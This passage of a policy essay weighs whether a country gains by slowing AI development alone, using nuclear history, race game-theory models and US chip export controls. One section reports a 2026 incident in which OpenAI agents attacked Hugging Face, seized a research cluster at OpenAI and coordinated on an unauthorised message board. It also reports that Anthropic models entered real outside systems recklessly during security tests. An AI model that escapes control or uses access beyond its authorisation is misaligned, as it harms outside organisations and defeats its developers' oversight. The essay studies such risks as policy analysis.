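A country that slows down can later restore most of what it gave up, but it cannot undo everything that happened before or during the slowdown. It cannot take back published weights, so deleting the best closed models would set developers back only to the best open ones, which are months behind. It also cannot make people forget a published method. South Africa's engineers still knew how its bombs worked after the government shredded the documents.

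Teams, by contrast, can be hard to put back together. South Africa laid off half the staff of its newest weapons laboratory in 1991. Kelley suspects that underemployed engineers elsewhere in the programme, who were making magnets suitable for centrifuges, may have helped A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

The United States lost knowledge of its own weapons in a similar way. In the 2000s it needed to make more Fogbank, a secret warhead material, but it had kept few records from the 1980s and nearly all the experts had left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. An AI company would probably recover faster, because it would keep its code and training logs, and its models could reconstruct some of what a departed team knew. But many of the researchers it let go would be working for its competitors by then.

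## Why might a country slow even if no rival does?

A country that slows alone may still benefit, because its own AI becomes less likely to harm it. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the payoff to a country that holds back alone (S) could then be greater than the payoff when everyone races (P).

Slowing AI development can protect the country that slows, while giving up weapons does this only to a limited extent. A warhead mainly endangers the people it is aimed at, and only when somebody fires it. An AI system that escapes control could do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, and the developer's own computers are the nearest target.

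### How far weapons endanger their owners

Nuclear weapons have sometimes endangered the countries that own them. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1957 a waste tank blew up at the Soviet plant that made plutonium for bombs, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people from the contaminated area.

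Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the American project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Katzke and Futerman quote one of them, Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity. He was arguing that a large enough danger justifies stopping even if the worst possible rival carries on.

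In 1983 scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could cool the Earth for months, an effect known as nuclear winter. A large nuclear attack might therefore ruin the attacker's own harvests even if nobody fired back, though researchers still dispute how severe the cooling would be. A state cannot escape this danger by scrapping its own warheads, because a war between two other states would produce the same smoke.

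These dangers seem to have had little influence on the states that gave up nuclear weapons. Ukraine is a partial exception, since the 1986 Chernobyl disaster turned many Ukrainians against everything nuclear. Most states could keep their bombs and reduce the risk of accidents with better locks and switches. Biological weapons put their owners in more danger because germs spread.

### A race in which some developers stay safe

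Economists and philosophers have built formal models of races in which the technology may harm its developers. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

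A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity; it measures how much a team minds losing, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

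s = μ / (e × n),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. No agreement is necessary. Each team takes full precautions because the added risk would cost it more than a better chance of winning is worth.

The formulas for the other cases give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions:

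| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge about the teams' abilities raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a close rival. A leader whose advantage in ability is at least e can still choose complete safety. This is a formal version of what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead".

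In this model a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also considers a game in which only the winner bears a risk. When that risk is high, the only stable strategy is to begin safely and cut corners later if the rival does. Against a rival that cuts corners from the start, a player using this strategy finishes just behind and never faces the winner's risk. Always developing safely is never stable, because a rival can overtake by cutting corners once. The result applies to disasters that harm only the developer, such as the loss of its own systems. If the disaster spreads to everyone, a country gains no safety by coming second.

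### Restraint that needs a partner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman consider two players, the United States and China. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that both states know this and put their survival first. They take these assumptions, without defending them, from people who want the United States to race, and argue that such people should fear the race.

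The argument for slowing alone has three parts. First, a state that expected to lose the AI race would have reason to attack before the race ended. Second, an AI that could defeat a rival's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it if it escaped control, and it would probably have improved too fast for safety methods to keep up. Third, the few people who controlled such an AI would have more power than a democracy could check.

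Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this account only if the second number in each cell belongs to the state named in the row.) The ordering is

R > T > P > S,

which they call a trust dilemma and others call a stag hunt. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma because a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too.

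A state that is sure its rival will race should also race, because racing is then worth 1 and restraint 0. But restraint can be the better choice even if the rival will probably race. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 1 + q, so restraint is better when q is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. The threshold is this low only because Katzke and Futerman chose a large payoff for joint restraint, as an illustration.

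Another of the paper's examples favours building. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. The paper therefore supports an agreement much more strongly than it supports slowing alone.

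Carlsmith's example leads to a similar result. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if his country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Slowing down while the rival rushes only raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent. But if the rival also holds back, the country should do the same, as long as it values the resulting world order at more than 56 per cent of one it leads. Carlsmith warns that assuming the rival will race can make it do so.

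*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees at once when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, or trust each other too little, both may race until disaster comes.

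In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is dangerous for teams to know how close their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it is useful for them to know whether their rivals have stopped. A country that slowed would ideally prove that it had done so without revealing the size of its lead, which is difficult when the evidence for both is on the same computers.

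### When slowing alone pays

Carlsmith also describes a case in which a country should slow down regardless of what its rival does. This can happen when rushing would add to the risk of extinction its rival already creates, and avoiding that added risk is a large enough gain to justify slowing down.

Suppose a disaster would cost a country 100, whichever country's AI caused it, and falling behind would cost 10. At full speed, the country's own AI has a 0.20 chance of causing a disaster. Slowing down cuts that to 0.05. If the rival's risk is r and the two risks are independent, the total risk is

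1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − r).

| Rival's risk before and after the country slows | Total risk at full speed | Total risk after slowing | Expected loss avoided | Net gain after paying 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, unchanged | 0.36 | 0.24 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.50, unchanged | 0.60 | 0.525 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.20, rising to 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.2875 | 7.25 | −2.75 |
| 0.50, falling to 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 17 | 7 |

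If the rival does not react, slowing benefits the country as long as the rival's risk is below one-third. Above that, a disaster is so likely anyway that the country's own caution makes too little difference. But even a small reaction from the rival can change whether slowing is worthwhile. If the rival's risk starts at 0.20, slowing stops being worthwhile if that risk rises above about 0.22. If it starts at 0.50, slowing becomes worthwhile if it falls below about 0.47.

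The table also includes the loss from falling behind when a disaster happens. This makes sense if the country survives the disaster, as it would a long disruption of the internet, but if it does not survive, its place in the race no longer matters. If the loss of 10 applies only when there is no disaster, and the rival does not react, slowing is the better choice at every level of rival risk short of certainty, so a rival's recklessness is a poor reason for the country to be reckless too.

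All these calculations assume that the total risk is the sum of the two countries' risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is not, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and a team that takes more care may lose to a less careful one. Accidents during development are more like the additive case, since one company's agents escaping doesn't stop another's from escaping. A final contest to build superintelligence may be closer to the winner-only case. The selfish reason for slowing alone is therefore stronger for development accidents than for a disaster from superintelligence, which many supporters of pacing fear most.

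### How a rival's risk might change

When the leader slows down, a rival may slow down too because it has less to copy, or it may take more risks because it sees a chance to overtake. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for three competing companies. Each decides what share of its compute to spend on capabilities research. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

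| Research share of the company that slows | Share its rivals then choose | Risk if one company slows | Risk if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow in each of these cases, but only a little. In general, they slow if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value. When one company slows, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less need to hurry. If the prize is small, a modest slowdown by one company can make the others speed up.

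Gan's payoff formula implies that a cautious company that cut its share to 10 per cent would keep roughly the same expected payoff, because the lower risk would nearly make up for its lower chance of winning. Cutting its share to 0.06 per cent would reduce that payoff by about a fifth. Both results assume a 75 per cent risk at full speed, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose a 50 per cent share.

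*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a less encouraging result for countries. In its model, a country that is six months ahead and stops completely has 12 months before its rival catches up. While the rival keeps racing, a domestic monthly ceiling on risk lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the risk to the world. So does a domestic waiting period before new models may do research, the kind of rule Amodei now supports. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end, when AI is most capable and the rival draws level. Gan assumes that the rival's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, so the rival's progress is more dangerous. Rules that reserve a minimum share of compute for other uses spread the delay more evenly.

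*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most favourable result for slowing alone. It models two firms that can pause and resume whenever they like while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. The firms race when risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable.

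When competitors pace themselves, the leader stops once it is far enough beyond the safe level, even if its rival is still racing. It then waits until safety research or the rival catches up. Meanwhile, the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits but does not add to the danger. The leader slows unilaterally for purely selfish reasons, but only for as long as it keeps its lead.

In the model, both firms prefer pacing if racing is risky enough. For example, if racing makes their profits grow by 20 per cent a year and safety research moves at half the speed of development, pacing lowers that growth by about ten percentage points. Both firms then prefer pacing if racing carries the equivalent of at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year.

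This model is more hopeful than *Racing to Ruin*, probably because stopping is not final. A leader that pauses stays ahead for a while and can resume. But pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

### What the accidents of 2026 cost

The Hugging Face incident showed that an AI developer's models can harm the developer as well as others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days in total at OpenAI for METR and reported on the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

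The agents also broke into OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they caused an outage in an internal service in early July and later took full control of a cluster of research computers. An internal team had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage did not understand what it meant. OpenAI discovered the full problem only after a security alert on 19 July.

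OpenAI then isolated the model mainly responsible, paused part of its training and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

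Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

These incidents show that a developer can lose control of its models before it releases them, and that this can delay its research, but not that the losses are large enough to make a country slow down. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic damage was minimal. His case rests on what more capable models might do. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, warns that it might be the last such warning.

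### Does pacing pay for itself by avoiding setbacks?

Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could be as fast as rushing because it avoids setbacks. This is true only if the slowdown is small enough. If a developer at full speed loses two months a year to setbacks, a slower developer that loses none makes the same progress at 83 per cent of full speed. At half speed, it would have to avoid six months of setbacks a year to keep up.

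In Gan's model of competing companies, cutting the compute spent on research delays a company less than proportionally, because extra chips bring diminishing returns and the company's supply of chips keeps growing. Halving research's share of compute, from 50 to 25 per cent, lengthens an 18-month path to very advanced AI by only about four months. A company could make up for that if being careful spared it four months of setbacks. But cutting the share to about 8 per cent adds 12 months, and nothing that happened to OpenAI in 2026 suggests that being careful could have saved it that much time.

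It is also uncertain whether a slower pace would have prevented the July incident. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. The company found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later version of the test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. OpenAI could have taken these precautions without slowing its research much. Haste may explain why it did not, though the company does not list haste among the causes.

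Developers facing this kind of accident are somewhat like a state that fits its bombs with better switches, because they have a selfish reason to take precautions. Slowing down is worthwhile for them mainly when those precautions need more time than they have. Amodei thinks they now lack that time, because models are improving faster than people can learn to control them.

### Who believes in the risk, and who would pay for it

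People who think the risk is small have little reason to slow alone. Gan cites estimates that range from the 75 per cent in AI Futures Project's example, through a forecasting group's 25 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, to medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they show how widely people disagree.

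Suppose, using the invented numbers above, that both countries have the same risk at full speed and that slowing removes three-quarters of a country's own risk. If a disaster is ten times as bad as falling behind, slowing is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 16 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, a disaster would have to be about 28 times as bad. Somebody who thinks the disaster would be extinction could easily accept that ratio, while somebody who has a bad cyberattack in mind probably would not. People who agree on the probability of a disaster can therefore still disagree about slowing down.

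Companies have a weaker selfish reason to slow than countries do because they do not bear the full loss from a disaster. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much damage the company does. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) observes that firms could make huge profits from superintelligence but would not pay for the harm if it went wrong. In the first row of the worked example, a company that bore only half the loss from a disaster would gain 6 and lose 10 by slowing. Parrack reports that OpenAI has sent notices about its agents' activity to more than 100 organisations, which presumably bore much of the trouble and expense.

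A government has reason to count the losses of all its citizens, so it may want to slow companies that would not slow themselves. It may still ignore the harm to other countries.

The third objection is that a less careful rival will build the same system anyway. MIRI's team, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough, because the second-place country would catch up and continue. It proposes a coalition that would control the supply of chips. The objection is strong if a country stops for good, but weaker if it slows only as much as it can while staying ahead. It also depends on the rival being less careful. If the rival took equal care, the country would still lose influence by falling behind, but a disaster would be no more likely.

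### Reducing a rival's reason to attack

A country might also slow down to avoid frightening its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that seems about to dominate the world through AI invites sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. Its rivals also have reason to fear that it will lose control of its AI, which would endanger them too. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists.

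Nuclear history offers some support for the idea that a country might attack a rival's programme to stop it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the strikes on Iran in 2025 had a similar purpose. However, all the targets were weaker states without nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would risk a war between nuclear powers.

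Slowing down could weaken a rival's motive for such an attack by making dominance look less likely or more distant. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if another country dominated it and expects to lose 20 by attacking. It has reason to attack if it puts the chance of being dominated above 20 per cent, so a slowdown that lowered its estimate from 25 to 15 per cent would remove the motive. But the rival would have to notice the slowdown and expect it to last, and neither is easy with AI.

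Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose a different way to reassure rivals. The United States would keep developing AI but show that it would never use the technology to threaten another country's survival. For example, it could make public commitments or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its models behave.

Patell and Guest see two main difficulties with reassuring rivals. AI might make a country so powerful that it could break a promise with little consequence, and a later government might not share the intentions of the one that made it. They are more hopeful if rivals doubt that dominance is possible or that the United States would abuse it, because a little reassurance might then be enough. They also note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and that Hendrycks and colleagues are among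 those who consider it most likely.

Unlike a promise, slowing down postpones the power that rivals fear, so they do not have to trust a country that already has it. But it may also narrow the gap between the two sides. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival has less reason to attack if it thinks it can win the race, but that a race that close would leave neither side any time for safety. A country that slowed to avoid an attack could therefore end up with less time to make its own AI safe, unless the rival slowed too.

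## Does control of chip supply protect a country that slows?

No state in the weapons cases could cut off what its rival needed. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union could go on growing germs in its own equipment. Ukraine, which gave up nuclear weapons, relied on Russia for the fuel in its nuclear power stations. The United States has great influence over who gets the best AI chips, so if it slowed its own developers, it could try to slow Chinese ones as well.

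### Who controls each stage

Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not make them. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, whose factories print the circuits onto silicon with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Cloud companies then install the finished chips in data centres. Several of these stages are chokepoints, controlled by so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut others off.

ASML has the firmest hold on the chip supply chain. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which no other company has ever managed to make, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until 2019. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell any of these machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype, but that it had not yet produced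 working chips.

| Stage | Who controls it | How long China might need to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with key parts from Germany and the United States | Probably until the 2030s |
| Advanced chip factories | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Probably until the 2030s, in quality and volume |
| High-speed memory | Two South Korean companies and one American | Several years |
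| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD | Partly done: Huawei designs AI chips |
| Data centres | Mostly American cloud companies outside China | One or two years each; China already builds its own |

Even TSMC took more than four years from announcing its first factory in Arizona to making chips there in volume. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, works without EUV machines, so it gets fewer usable chips from each wafer and the chips perform worse. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. These dates are rough estimates. The group expects the crucial period for AI to be 2027 and 2028, but concedes that China will be in a strong position if that period comes in the 2030s instead.

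The United States directly controls only part of the chip supply chain. It controls much of the rest through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over certain foreign goods that depend on American technology or software. TSMC therefore needs American permission to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer, even though its factories are in Taiwan.

### Earlier attempts to control uranium

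The United States and Britain tried to control the world's uranium supply before they had a bomb. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore, mainly from the Belgian Congo, which had the richest mine. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, believed by the end of 1945 that the Trust controlled about 97 per cent of the world's output. He thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took only four. Soviet troops had seized more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Soviet miners soon found more in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Uranium turned out to be fairly easy to find for a state willing to mine poor ore.

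Later controls covered equipment as well as ore. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. American pressure also stopped France from selling South Korea and Pakistan plants for separating plutonium. South Korea shelved its weapons programme, but Pakistan continued its own using centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had stolen. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s, South Africa enriched its own uranium.

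Controls on nuclear supplies kept some states from getting the bomb and delayed others. No state used them to hold back an established nuclear rival while giving up its own weapons.

Chips should be easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, while advanced chipmaking depends on skills that a few companies built up over decades. A rival also needs a constant supply of chips because frontier AI takes more compute every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. If China's stock of chips stayed the same while America's grew 2.8-fold a year, an American advantage of 9 to 1 would become 25 to 1 within a year.

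### More compute as a cushion

Control of the chip supply could help a country that slows in two ways. With more compute, the country can do faster research later if it needs to. It also has leverage, because it can tighten limits on its rival's access to chips or trade that access for something else.

Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, relies mainly on the cushion when he argues that the United States can afford to pace. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The ratio between leading companies is only the 3.5 to 1 mentioned earlier, presumably because more large companies share the American total. It gives an advantage of just 1.9 to 1 in research speed because researchers cannot run every experiment at the same time. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so Parrack's figures imply that

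research speed ∝ √compute.

Under this rule, a company that halves its research compute loses only 29 per cent of its speed. Larsen and Dean's example, in which capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, shows how much slowing the cushion could pay for. If a Chinese competitor stayed at 64 per cent, an American company with 3.5 times as much compute would have

3.5 × 19/64 ≈ 1.04

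times as much for research, and the two would advance at almost the same speed. Under a 15 per cent cap, the American company would be about 9 per cent slower than the Chinese one. The cushion is therefore just about large enough for the slowdown that Larsen and Dean have in mind, provided that the square-root rule holds.

Nobody has established that control of chip supply protects a country that slows. The estimate of a 1.9-fold American advantage at full speed assumes that speed rises with the 0.5 power of compute. The advantage would be 1.5-fold with the 0.3 power and 2.4-fold with the 0.7 power. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI improves, because the same chips will then run both the experiments and the AI researchers who design them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also ties the pace of progress to the growth of compute, but its model assumes that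 labour does not limit progress. The model would no longer hold if AI researchers could speed up progress through better software alone, and a small lead in models might then matter more than a large lead in chips.

### Where the figure of 17 comes from

Parrack also argues that the United States could match China's research and still have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. To check this, give China 1 unit of compute and the United States 9. If each country spends half a unit on research, the ratio of what remains is

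(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17.

The calculation is right if American companies together devote as much to research as Chinese companies do. But Parrack writes that each American frontier company could match the Chinese effort. If four of them each devoted half a unit to research, the United States would have 7 units left, 14 times as much as China.

Either figure would be a large advantage in running AI across the economy and the armed forces. Parrack suggests that the United States could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. Outnumbering attackers may help less than this suggests, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim compares a country short of compute to a manufacturer with few factories. Such a country can still train a competitive model, since even American companies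 have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, but it cannot serve as many customers or try as many approaches.

Estimates of the total ratio differ. Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Astral Codex Ten puts it at 10 to 1, based on the total operations each side's chips can perform. Definitions probably explain some of the difference. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, and gets 6 or 7 to 1 for 2027. Counting only chips inside China would show a bigger gap. The estimates also come from different dates, and smuggled chips are hard to count. Parrack's 17 becomes 13 if the ratio is 7 and 19 if the ratio is 10, so his conclusion does not depend much on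 which estimate is right.

### Pooled chips, failed controls and a lost lead

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. China might pool its compute while the United States could not, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the point about pooling: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." China needs only one company that can match the Americans. When CSIS made its assessment, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, and China had enough chips to match them and possibly to match runs of 300,000 to 500,000. But if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to assemble.

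The square-root rule gives an idea of how much pooling and smuggling would matter. If the leading American company has a quarter of its country's compute, it has 2.25 units, compared with 1 unit for all of China.

| Situation | American company's speed relative to the Chinese effort | The same, after the American company halves its research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 1.9 | 1.3 |
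| Chinese companies pool all their compute | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Controls fail and the Chinese company doubles its compute | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| China doubles its compute and pools it | 1.1 | 0.75 |

Either problem alone would leave the American company with some advantage if it kept going at full speed. Together they would nearly remove that advantage, so an American slowdown would let China move ahead. But full pooling is an extreme assumption, because the government would have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and chips scattered among many data centres are hard to use for a single training run.

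If the United States fell behind by accident, its chips would help it recover. A company three months behind but moving at 1.9 times its rival's speed would catch up in about three and a half months. But the rival's better models might speed up its research, which would delay the recovery or, as Brose fears, prevent it.

### Access to chips as leverage

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) propose using trade to get both countries to slow. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual slowdown.

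For such a threat to work, China has to expect refusal to cost more than it gains by racing on. If the gain is G, the damage from throttling is L, and China thinks the United States will carry out the threat with probability p, it should accept the deal when

p × L > G.

Suppose China's gain from defying the threat (G) is 20 and its loss if Washington throttles its chip supply (L) is 50. The threat then works if China thinks Washington is at least 40 per cent likely to act. If Chinese factories improve until the loss would be only 25, the required likelihood rises to 80 per cent. Once the loss falls below 20, even certainty that Washington would act is not enough to deter China. Leverage is therefore most useful while China still depends on foreign chips.

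The threat also depends on China keeping its access to chips if it agrees to slow. If the United States would tighten controls anyway, China gains nothing by slowing. A country gets the largest cushion by immediately denying its rival as many chips as it can, but it then has little left to threaten. It could still offer to relax the controls, though that would shrink the cushion.

Rented chips offer more leverage than exported ones, because an American cloud company can end a customer's access at once, while a chip that China has bought keeps working. Rhodium Group considers a policy under which American cloud companies would handle China's remote access to chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, wanted to keep China dependent on American compute and argued that tighter controls would only push it towards self-reliance, though Nvidia would also have gained from the sales.

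Goldstein and Salib point out that if both countries slow by the same percentage, the one with nine times as much compute stays ahead, which they say China will reject. Leverage alone cannot remove this difficulty, so an acceptable deal might have to let China narrow the gap. Anthropic is more hopeful about negotiating from strength, and thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its advantage in compute. The Washington think tank IFP puts less weight on pressure. It recommends that the two governments use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways of verifying them.

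### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's chips could get round the export controls by renting the chips over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, issued a rule against this that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade the restrictions on physical shipments.

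*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the number in the training runs that CSIS describes. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several connected sites.

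Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the agency's claims about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal could be contested, so the rule may lead to lawsuits.

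A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported the delays that people familiar with Chinese companies expected. Moonshot thought its major releases could come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

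If doubling the time between releases means halving the speed of research, the square-root rule implies that Moonshot would lose about three-quarters of its research compute. The company was already short of chips in July, when it suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

A loss on this scale would let the United States slow down while giving up much less of its lead. In the toy model of copying used earlier, the follower makes six months of progress a year on its own, and its lag shrinks from six months to three when the leader slows by a quarter. If a shortage of chips cut the follower's own progress to three months a year, the leader could slow by a quarter and keep its full six-month lead.

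But so far these effects are forecasts from anonymous sources. Moonshot might get licences, find other suppliers or use Chinese chips. The rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of better defences against distillation, which one source partly blamed for the delay at Z.AI.

### Smuggling and Chinese chipmaking

Chip controls have often been weaker in practice than on paper. Rhodium Group describes how American officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, for supplying compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly delayed blacklisting the firm for months, despite pressure from within the administration, and acted only on 23 November 2026.

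Rhodium Group estimates how the ratio of American to Chinese compute would change under two policies. Under a looser policy, the United States would sell China remote access through American cloud companies. Under a strict one, it would enforce the November rule, stop smuggling and withdraw licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip. The strict policy would double the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 the result would depend heavily on Chinese factories:

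| American policy | 2030 ratio if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030 ratio if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser access | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement therefore gives the United States its most reliable advantage in the next year or two. This suits a plan such as Amodei's, in which he asks for an extra year or two for safety work, much better than it suits a slowdown that has to last a decade.

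China had begun to replace American chips before the latest rule. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* describes how Huawei's Ascend chips were gaining customers and DeepSeek was turning to domestic suppliers. It argues that the American decision to license more sales interrupted this substitution, which gives some support to Huang's case for selling. But every chip Nvidia sells to China immediately reduces the American advantage.

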